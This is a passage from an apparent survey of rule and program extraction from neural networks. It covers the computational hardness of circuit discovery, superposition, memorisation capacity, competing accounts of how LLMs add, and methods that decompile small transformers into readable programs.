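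A symbolic description can be as hard to analyze as the network it came from, even if it is easier to read. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) examines the task of finding the fewest features of an input that are enough for a positive classification. This task is NP-hard for some neural networks, but also for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and for decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules.

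Researchers who study LLMs often look for a circuit, the part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, before they try to write rules. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed this search in multilayer perceptrons, which also serve as layers in transformers. They focused mainly on sufficient circuits, sets of neurons that still produce the network's output when all the others are removed. A sufficient circuit is local if it only has to do this for given inputs, and global if it has to do so for every possible input.

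| What one wants to find or check | Given inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a set size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (a harder class) |
| A small group of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small group whose activations, copied from another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any small group from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
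| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable | fast algorithm | open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | fast algorithm | open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. A local circuit can be checked by running it on the given input. No such check exists for a global circuit, because failure on a single untested input would refute it, so finding one belongs to a harder class of problems. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that match a network on a test data set often fail on other inputs.

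Sufficient circuits are hard to find even when the network is shallow, with few inputs and outputs and small weights, and the circuit itself is small. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000, and the exponent rises with the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, on standard assumptions, no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general, even with all these limits in place. They also ruled out several kinds of approximation, including fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit.

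Circuits are easier to find when the requirements are weaker. A "quasi-minimal" circuit needs only one neuron known to be indispensable and may contain many superfluous ones. Removing neurons one at a time, in any order, is enough to find such a circuit. If the full network gives the right output and an empty network doesn't, the output must change at some step. The neurons left just before the first change form a sufficient circuit, and the next neuron to be removed is indispensable to it. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron.

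Conmy and colleagues' 2023 algorithm for finding circuits automatically also removes components one at a time, as long as the behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones. That would explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm works on every network. The proofs use networks built to encode hard puzzles, and training on text may never produce anything like them. SAT is also NP-hard, yet SAT solvers routinely solve very large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate the NP-complete circuit problems into SAT and use the same solvers. The results also hold for shallow networks, so they don't show that depth itself makes extraction hard.

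D'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Neural-Symbolic Computing* that combinatorial rule extraction doesn't scale to current networks, even with a provably sound method that orders the possibilities to narrow the search. Interest in extraction declined as a result, until researchers began to apply it to single layers or modules. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This evidence is indirect, since a search can also fail if it examines neurons while the network stores its features in some other way.

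### Overlapping features

Decompositional methods work best when each unit stands for one thing. Superposition violates this condition. A layer's activations form a vector with one dimension per unit, and a feature is a direction in that space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the vector extends in its direction. If two directions are perpendicular, one can read either feature without interference from the other. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions.

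It has room for many more if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. In a plane, three lines through one point can all be 60° apart. In three dimensions, the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, are all 63.4° apart. Geometers know larger arrangements of the same kind:

| Dimensions | Perpendicular lines | Lines at equal angles | Angle between any two | Overlap (cosine of the angle) |
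|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 63.4° | 0.45 |
| 7 | 7 | 28 | 70.5° | 0.33 |
| 23 | 23 | 276 | 78.5° | 0.20 |

In larger spaces, choosing directions at random is enough to keep their overlaps small. Suppose each entry of a d-dimensional vector is 1/√d or −1/√d, decided by a coin toss. The chance that two such vectors overlap by more than ε, measured by the absolute value of their dot product, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is at most e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is below 1. Some choice of N vectors therefore has no such pair.

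For overlaps of at most 0.1 (angles between about 84° and 96°), this guarantees roughly 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with about eight billion parameters. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 squares the guaranteed number, to about 780 million.

The overlaps can cause errors when reading features. One reads a feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends in its direction, and every other feature present adds its overlap to the reading. In the 23-dimensional example, suppose each feature present has strength 1 and a reading above 0.5 counts as "present". If two features are present, an absent one reads at most 0.4 and a present one at least 0.8, so there are no mistakes. With three present, an absent feature can read 0.6 and count as present. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at the same time.

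In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that training produces such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

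When a layer of 23 units represents 276 features as directions, its units can't each have a single meaning. If each direction has length 1, the squares of its 23 components add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem. The squares for all the directions therefore add up to 276, an average of 12 per unit. Each direction can contribute at most 1 to a unit's total, so a unit must respond to at least 12 features on average. A rule for such a unit would have to list a dozen or more conditions, which might be unrelated.

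In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) regard superposition as the main reason the MLP layers of transformers are hard to read. Superposition may also have contributed to the poor rules that Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted from their 128-unit layer, though they did not test for it.

Superposition hides features without destroying them. Sparse autoencoders try to work out the features' directions from a large number of recorded activations, which is possible in principle if only a few features are present at a time. But finding a direction is only part of the task. Sawant and Krejčí note that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, can show that information is present without showing how the network uses it.

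Scale alone is also a poor explanation for superposition. Superposition occurs even in two dimensions, and a larger network has more dimensions to spread its features over. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than the number of units, so a larger network can also store many more features that nobody can find by looking at one unit at a time.

### The amount there is to describe

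Even someone who could find every feature would still have to write the results down. Suppose a data set assigns each of a million invented people to one of 1,000 employers at random. Specifying one employer takes about 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so the whole set contains about 10 million bits. If a network learns all of it, a description that always gives the network's answers must also contain about 10 million bits, because a shorter one couldn't distinguish between all the possible data sets. Better notation, such as M-of-N rules, can shorten the description of a pattern, but it wouldn't help here because the assignments are random.

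In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small language models on invented biographies to measure how much factual knowledge such models can hold. The models stored at most about 2 bits of information per parameter (a single weight or bias), which took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random sequences instead, so that a model could reduce its errors only by memorising, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could produce when prompted with a name, whereas Morris and colleagues measured how much the trained model helped to compress its training data.

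For a model with a trillion parameters, these figures give 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. If the model stores each parameter in 16 bits, the description would be between an eighth and a quarter of the model's size. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, because so much of it is predictable. At 3,000 letters a page, a complete description in English would fill between 670 million and 1.2 billion pages.

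This is a long extrapolation from small models. The largest that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and a trillion is almost 700 times as many. The figures also measure how much a model can store, and nobody has shown that a frontier-scale model is full. Real text repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once. Much of what a model learns from it is patterns, which take up less space than random facts.

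Extraction methods tend to produce longer descriptions than necessary. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler warn in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that naively extracted rule sets are usually redundant and as hard to understand as the network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add that researchers working on extraction often pay little attention to pruning, the step that removes superfluous rules. Programs recovered from small transformers also get longer as the number of layers increases.

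The estimate applies only to a complete description, which would reproduce everything the model has learned and fill a library. Many uses need much less. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affects a model's treatment recommendations needs a description of only that behaviour, which could fit on a page.

A description can be useful even if it is too long to read in full. In a telephone directory, for example, it is easy to look up an entry and correct it. If most of a model's capacity holds separate facts, a searchable collection of triples could work the same way. A complete description of a trillion-parameter model would therefore be too long to read, but not necessarily too long to produce.

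### A behaviour without a single rule

Most extraction methods assume that there is a definite rule to find. Two groups have studied how medium-sized LLMs add, and they give different accounts, even though the rule for addition is well known.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division of two numbers in Llama 3 8B and 70B and in two older models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They found that individual neurons in the MLP layers responded to simple numerical patterns and made answers that fitted those patterns more likely. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found no general procedure.

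Suppose a model is computing 47 + 35. One neuron might respond when the answer is between 80 and 89 and raise the probability of all ten numbers in that range. Another might respond when the answer ends in 2 and raise the probability of 2, 12, 22 and so on. Only 82 is raised by both. Neither neuron performs the addition itself, and the model will get a sum wrong if too few of these patterns cover it.

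To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues sorted the important neurons by the type of pattern they responded to. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the combined heuristics account for most, but not all, of the models' accuracy on these problems.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. The sum 47 + 35 shows how angles on these circles can be used for addition. On a circle with a period of 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 47 sits at 252°, the same angle as 7, and 35 sits at 180°. These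 angles add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of the sum. On a circle with a period of 100, each step is 3.6°, so 47 sits at 169.2° and 35 at 126°. These add up to 295.2°, the position of 82.

In their main test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the activations, replaced the activations with points on the fitted helix, and measured how well the model still predicted the sum. The fitted points preserved much of the effect of the real activations, which is evidence that the model uses this representation. The evidence for the trigonometric rule is weaker, because they could not determine exactly how the MLP layers turn the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum.

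GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. If a neuron responds to every answer that ends in 2, its response repeats every ten numbers, as a position on the ten-step circle does. But the accounts lead to different predictions, because a trigonometric rule should work equally well for every pair of numbers in its range, while a set of heuristics may not cover every pair.

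Neither study settles this, because both tested how much of the model's performance depended on the neurons or representations in question, and neither measured fidelity in the usual sense. Measuring fidelity would require writing each account as a program that predicts the model's answer to every sum.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of an LLM, depending on how they carry out the analysis. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to the paper, the result also depends on assumptions made in the search. Circuit searches usually treat each component as performing a single operation, although superposition makes this doubtful. This simplification saves enough time to make the search feasible in LLMs, but the search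 then generally tests algorithms specified in advance and can't discover an unexpected one.

The older literature on rule extraction had a partial safeguard against arbitrary results. Zhou explains that the standard criteria for judging extracted rules included consistency, meaning that rules extracted after different training runs classify the test examples the same way. But consistent rules can still describe different ways for the network to reach its answers. For example, a formula and a list of heuristics could agree on every sum in a test set.

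Sawant and Krejčí write that finding circuits would become combinatorially unsolvable unless similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. That seems too strong, since a given network's weights are fixed, and researchers can study them whatever circuits other networks develop. Without such similarity, however, they would have to start again with each new model.

A bag of heuristics is still a set of rules that one can write down, since each heuristic has a condition and a conclusion. If Nikankin and colleagues are right, extraction remains possible, but the result is longer and less general than the rule for addition that people learn at school. Anyone who extracted the school rule from these models would overstate what the models had learned. The models in both studies are also much smaller than frontier models, which may add in some other way.

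### Errors that accumulate

A description of a deep network has to link many steps, and an error in one can make later steps wrong. Suppose a description has 100 steps and each is right for 99 per cent of inputs. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the final answer wrong, the overall fidelity is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For an overall fidelity of 90 per cent, each step would have to be right for about 99.9 per cent of inputs.

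The result depends heavily on assuming that the steps fail independently. Overall fidelity is 99 per cent if all 100 steps fail on the same 1 per cent of inputs, but zero if each step fails on a different 1 per cent. Measuring each step separately, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez did with their layers, is therefore a poor guide to the fidelity of the whole description.

Some evidence suggests that depth makes extraction less accurate in practice. Deep belief networks consist of several layers trained one after another. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues report that extracting conjunctions from the first layer of these networks was fast and effective, but extracting rules from higher layers reduced accuracy.

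However, an error in one step may not reach the output. If a unit's total is far above the level at which it turns on, a small mistake in the total doesn't change whether it turns on. A later layer may also not use the part of the residual stream that the description gets wrong. The simplest way to check whether errors affect the output is to measure the fidelity of the complete description, but the result may not hold for inputs unlike those in the test.

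Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for such guarantees in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to find the largest number in a short sequence. Each model had a single attention layer with one head and no MLP layer. The researchers aimed to prove that a model is right on at least a certain share of all possible sequences. Shorter proofs tend to guarantee a share further below the model's true accuracy.

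The longest proof runs the model on every sequence. With four numbers per sequence and 64 possible values for each number, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, sequences. The result is exact, but the proof requires no understanding of the model and quickly becomes impossible for larger tasks.

A shorter proof uses the way the model works. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into the output. Whether the answer is right therefore depends mainly on three values: the largest number, the largest of the others and the last number in the sequence, where the model makes its prediction. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of these values. For each combination, the proof considers only the least favourable way to fill in the rest of the sequence. This takes far fewer steps, but it guarantees a lower accuracy, because most sequences are more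 favourable than that.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism and generally gave weaker guarantees, but the guarantees were stronger when that understanding was more faithful to the model. Such proofs can therefore test a description on every input instead of a sample.

Noise in the weights limited the shortest proofs. These proofs replace a large table of weights with a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more attention", plus a remainder that had no structure anyone could describe briefly. In practice the remainder's effects were small and largely cancelled out, and the models were nearly always right. But a short proof can't account for how the effects cancel, so it has to assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. When the model multiplies several such tables together, these pessimistic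 assumptions multiply too. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unstructured error as a key obstacle to short proofs, and they encountered it in models with a single layer.

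## Recovering whole programs from small transformers

A program can count, so unlike a finite automaton, it can express the general rule for balanced brackets. Programs are also harder to extract than automata, because the extraction method must identify what quantities the network stores as well as how it updates them. Researchers have extracted programs from small networks trained on a single task. Most of these networks either had an ordinary design and happened to learn a short solution, or had a design that forced them to compute in a readable way.

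### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presents MIPS, a system that trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into a Python program without human help. One part of the network updates the state, and another computes the output from that state. MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right.

Even the smallest network's weights usually look random. Rotating or stretching the space of states changes no outputs if the weights are adjusted to compensate, so training can end in any of countless equivalent versions. MIPS therefore applies a fixed series of transformations that reduce the interactions between the state's dimensions, then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number. For the task of adding the last five numbers, this changed the resulting program from one that mixed five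 variables with constants such as 198 and 483 to one that stored the last five numbers in five variables and added them.

Next, MIPS turns the states into whole numbers. For example, a one-dimensional state might take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and MIPS can replace the state with k. With more dimensions, MIPS looks for a grid in the same way. If the number of clusters of states is a power of two, MIPS can treat each cluster as a combination of bits. It then tries every assignment of bit patterns to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters allow 24 assignments and eight allow 40,320, but sixteen allow about 21 trillion.

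The network now amounts to tables that list the new state and output for each case. The last step is symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits input-output data. For bits, MIPS starts with a formula that lists every input combination that gives 1, then looks for a shorter one. For whole numbers, it first tries a weighted sum and, if that doesn't fit, searches combinations of basic operations.

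In the task of adding two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which represented two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The extracted program starts with a carry of 0 and reads one digit of each number at a time, from right to left. The digit of the answer is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the carry and the two digits) are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. For 11 + 01, or 3 + 1, the first step adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. The second adds 1, 0 and the carry, and again writes 0 and carries 1. The third writes the carry, which gives 100, or 4. Michaud and colleagues then proved with a verification tool that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length.

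MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, wrote correct programs for 30 of the 62 from examples of inputs and outputs. It failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved, so together they solved 43. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but MIPS's own result is still informative because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so all 30 of its failures happened during extraction.

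These networks were tiny. Sixteen of the tasks needed a state of only one number, and none needed more than 81. MIPS sometimes failed because noise put a few wrong entries in a table, so no short formula fitted it exactly, although a person could still see the pattern. In other cases it failed because the network stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most common number in a list. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. People would use almost the same algorithm for each base, and for each modulus, so MIPS can fail to read a network even when the task is simple.

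### Translating a transformer into RASP

The MIPS paper left transformers to future work. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, introduced a suitable target language, RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. A "select" operation compares every position in a sequence with the others, and an "aggregate" operation collects information from the selected positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A later compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) go in the opposite direction, from transformers trained in the usual way to RASP programs.

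The translation begins with two variables whose meaning is clear, the token at each position and the position's number. The transformer adds their vectors at the start of the residual stream. An attention head computes how strongly one position attends to another by taking the dot product of a vector computed from the first and a vector computed from the second. Since each vector is the sum of a token part and a position part, the product expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position.

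Huang and colleagues write each term as a separate select operation with its own table of numbers. The rows and columns of these tables stand for tokens or positions rather than unlabelled dimensions of the residual stream. For example, in the table that pairs tokens with tokens, the entry for "a" and "b" gives how strongly an "a" tends to attend to a "b". Because the rows and columns get their meaning from the network's input, nobody has to choose an interpretation of internal units.

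A head passes on information about both tokens and positions, so it creates two new variables, and heads in the next layer create further variables from these. The program therefore has one variable for every path that information can take through the attention heads. The translation treats the MLP layers as element-wise operations and finally turns the variables into a score for each possible next token.

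Layer normalisation prevents the program from treating variables separately. Before each layer, it subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This divisor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one variable depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with hardly any change in the model's outputs, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. They prove that if this assumption holds exactly, the program's outputs are identical to the transformer's.

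The proof puts no useful limit on the program's length. With four heads per layer, every existing variable gives rise to four new ones. If the translation also splits each MLP layer into operations with one input each, this doubles the total, so every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head needs a select operation for every pair of variables, so the number of lines grows even faster:

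| Layers, with four heads each | Variables | Lines of program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

A fifth layer would bring the total to about 1.6 billion lines. The number doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream, which is an advantage over earlier translations into logic, which needed a separate formula for each dimension.

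### Pruning 16 million lines to three

Most of these lines have no effect on the answers. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues place an adjustable gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal with the same constant for every input, so no information gets through. Training balances closing as many gates as possible against keeping the pruned model's output probabilities close to the original's. The same training also sets the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalisation.

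The pruning doesn't require the full list of 16 million lines because it starts with connections between whole heads and layers, each of which corresponds to many lines. It splits only the surviving connections into paths for a second round, then removes individual select operations in a third.

The clearest example is a task in which the model has to name the most frequent character in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer model and a four-layer model on it, both with four heads per layer. Their translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduces each to the same three steps:

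1. Average the tokens at all positions, giving each position equal weight.
2. Use each token's share of this average as its score.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that the token with the highest score is the most probable.

Ignoring the start and end tokens, the first step gives 0.2 for "a", 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 for "c" on the string "babcb", so the answer is "b". The program does not depend on the string's length. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer models from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different sets of connections across the ten models, but all ten gave the same program.

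After pruning, the method replaces the remaining tables and functions, where possible, with primitives, which are simple operations from a handwritten library. One primitive selects the position just before the current one, and another selects positions whose value equals the current one. These two are enough for a program that copies a string with no repeated tokens. The program first records the preceding token at every position. To continue the copy after the token 14, it finds the position whose preceding token was 14 and outputs the token there. Researchers had already found this mechanism by hand in language models and named it an induction head.

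A replacement stays only if the program still matches the model. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the operations that compute the final scores and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. For the rest, a reader still has to work out what each operation does by studying either a table of numbers with labelled rows and columns or a set of sample inputs and outputs.

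The program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how such reading works. Its first line averages the tokens seen so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, but not how many there are. The start marker occurs only once, so its share can serve as a unit for measuring the other two. The program then compares the opening and closing shares, whereas an automaton would need a separate state for each depth. An MLP operation allows another opening bracket only while the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the start marker's share. The program allows a closing bracket when the opening share is larger, and lets the string end when the two are equal.

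### Which transformers could be decompiled

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but are far smaller. They have one, two or four layers, with one, two or four heads each, and a residual stream with 16, 64 or 256 dimensions. The largest has roughly three million weights by the usual formula for this design. All were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues then tested them on inputs of up to 150, because earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers can handle longer inputs than they trained on if the task has a short RASP program.

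Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, a strict form of fidelity. It is the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the model at every scored position. Decompilation succeeds if some program matches the model on at least 90 per cent of random inputs of up to 150 tokens, and the shortest such program is the result. They say they chose the 90 per cent threshold by common sense, and the average match accuracy in successful cases was 95 per cent.

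There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the model had to say which symbols could come next. The results for the best model on each task were as follows:

| Type of task | Did the model handle longer inputs? | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Algorithmic | No | 0 | 3 |
| Formal language | Yes | 9 | 5 |
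| Formal language | No | 0 | 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and binary addition. The addition model got only half its answers right even at the lengths it had trained on, so it had no correct algorithm to extract.

Repeating the training from ten random starting points for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks showed a looser connection between accuracy on the longest inputs and whether a model could be decompiled. On one task, which combined three majority votes in a single string, two of the ten models could be decompiled, although none reached 90 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs. On another, all ten reached 90 per cent, but only seven could be decompiled.

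The test itself may also explain part of the link. A model that fails on long inputs may give erratic answers there, which no short program could match. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest ones. When the program only had to match the model on the shorter inputs, decompilation succeeded for three of the six. For the other three, replacing the divisors in layer normalisation with constants still brought the match close to zero, and the method found no readable program even though they were almost perfect on those inputs.

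Huang and colleagues regard failures on models that can't handle longer inputs as a finding about transformers, not a fault of the method. That is reasonable if the model relies on a collection of special cases. But a failure doesn't show that no short program exists. They acknowledge that the method can miss one when the model relies on layer normalisation, which explains all five failures on formal languages that the models had mastered. One of the five was the language of brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded at depths two, four and twelve.

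### Transformers that can only learn programs

Researchers can also restrict a transformer's design so that it always corresponds to a program, instead of decompiling an ordinary one. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) gave each head its own part of the residual stream to write to, so outputs never overlap. This rules out superposition and makes the stream a list of named variables. Each head reads one variable at the current position and uses a learned table to determine which value to search for elsewhere. It then copies a value from the nearest position that matches, or from the start of the sequence if none does. The MLP layers work as lookup tables, and a special kind of head can count matches.

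Ordinary training can't directly handle discrete choices such as which variable a head reads, because there is no small step from one variable to another. Friedman and colleagues therefore start with mixtures. A head might read 60 per cent of one variable and 40 per cent of another, and training adjusts the shares. Lowering a setting called the temperature during training pushes each mixture towards a single option. At the end, they keep only the most probable option for each choice and convert the network into Python code that gives exactly the same outputs. They report that these networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting, matching brackets and finding names in text.

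Because the code is an exact copy of the final network, any mistake it makes is also the network's. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that there can be many. Earlier work had scored each output token separately, so an answer with one wrong digit still counted as mostly right. They also scored whole answers, using the best network they had trained for each task:

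| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Perfect test scores could also mislead. One program, which labels each item in a list with the number of times its value occurs, got every sampled test right. A solver, which searches for inputs that violate a specification, then found that the program fails on a list of seven 4s. The code shows that the program counts the 4s correctly but cannot output 7, because no list in the training data had 7 as an answer. It outputs 6 instead.

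Lee and colleagues ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols. It was wrong on 42 of them. A random sample of a thousand of these lists would include none of the 42 about 88 per cent of the time. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts to the training data, five newly trained networks got every list right. Extraction succeeded completely here, since people could read the program, trace the error, correct the cause and check the result exhaustively.

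The ranking program is hard to explain fully even though each line of its code is clear, because its output depends on the sum of many learned weights. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should rank the values 4, 3, 1, but it outputs 4, 4, 1. Before the count of 4s is included, 3 scores 15.9 for second place and 4 scores 15.8. The program correctly counts four 4s, but this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program outputs 4 again. Lee and colleagues say that they explained particular answers but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

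Accuracy can also fall when mixtures are replaced with single options. Partway through training on addition, one network got 90.5 per cent of whole answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2 per cent right. The network had evidently relied on the mixtures. With better training data and settings, the final programs for addition reached 76.3 per cent.

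### Extracting formulas with the Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs mostly work with categories and counts. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, whose residual stream is a list of numbers, including fractions. Each attention head copies one number from one position. Small MLPs do all the arithmetic, usually taking two numbers and returning one. As in Transformer Programs, lowering the temperature during training turns mixtures into definite choices.

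To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test whether each attention head always looks back a fixed number of steps or always picks the largest or smallest value among recent positions. For each small MLP, they record the inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find a formula that fits them, which is feasible because a function of two numbers is easy to search for. Finally, they work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula until only the inputs remain.

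One task is to determine whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If x is the current bit and w the previous one, the extracted program simplifies to x + w − 2xw, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. This exact formula appears only after rounding. The raw program is much messier, and with the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues print, it simplifies to about 0.99x + 0.99w − 2.00xw + 0.01. The rounding doesn't affect the answer for bits, because the raw output is always close to 0 or 1.

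The published comparison covers 24 tasks with whole-number answers and five with fractions. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24. On the other four, they scored 99 per cent on binary addition (where MIPS had been perfect), 98 per cent on balanced brackets, 67 per cent on binary division by 3, and only 2 per cent on the motion of a body in a magnetic field. MIPS had also failed on the last two. The average errors were below 0.01 on the five tasks with fractions, which MIPS can't handle.

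Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes, so these results come from a selected set. They also acknowledge that the design gives up expressive power for readability. A head that copies a single number can't gather information from the whole input in one step, so a computation that depends on many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. An ordinary attention head can average over every position in one step, and the three-line program for finding the most frequent character relies on this averaging.

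Several of the tasks come from physics, where symbolic regression often aims to find a law and not just a formula that fits. For a body on a spring, the network learned y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t), where x is the input and y the output. If y is the body's position, x is an outside push, and the mass and stiffness are both 1, this is Newton's second law in discrete steps. The acceleration, y(t) − 2y(t−1) + y(t−2), equals the push minus the spring's pull, x(t) − y(t−1).

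Zhang and colleagues then prevented the network from using the two most recent positions. The network then learned y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1) instead. Substituting for y(t−1) in the first formula gives this one, so both make the same predictions. But the second has no term that looks like an acceleration or the pull of a spring, and someone who saw only it might not recognise the law behind it. Symbolic regression can therefore recover an exact formula from a network without recovering the explanation a physicist would want.

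### What the successful cases have in common

In all these cases the network learned one narrow task, with a small set of symbols or numbers as input. Researchers can therefore say what a correct program would be and test an extracted one thoroughly. Checking all 335,922 lists was feasible only because the lists had at most seven items. With the same six symbols and up to 20 items, there would be more than four quadrillion lists.

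The researchers also chose a notation that suited the task before they began. When the notation doesn't suit the network, extraction can fail even on a trivial problem. For example, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer fully learned the set of strings made up only of the letter "a" whose length is a multiple of four, which a four-state automaton describes completely. Huang and colleagues still couldn't turn that transformer into a program in their version of RASP, and decompilation also failed for other formal languages. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which notation would fit, and different behaviours might need different ones.

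Finally, even if a short solution exists, the network has to have learned it. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model receives two numbers and counts from the first to the second. Only one of ten training runs produced a model that could do this for long inputs, and that model was also the only one they could decompile. The medium-sized language models that seem to add by combining many heuristics may, like the other nine, have failed to learn a short solution that exists.

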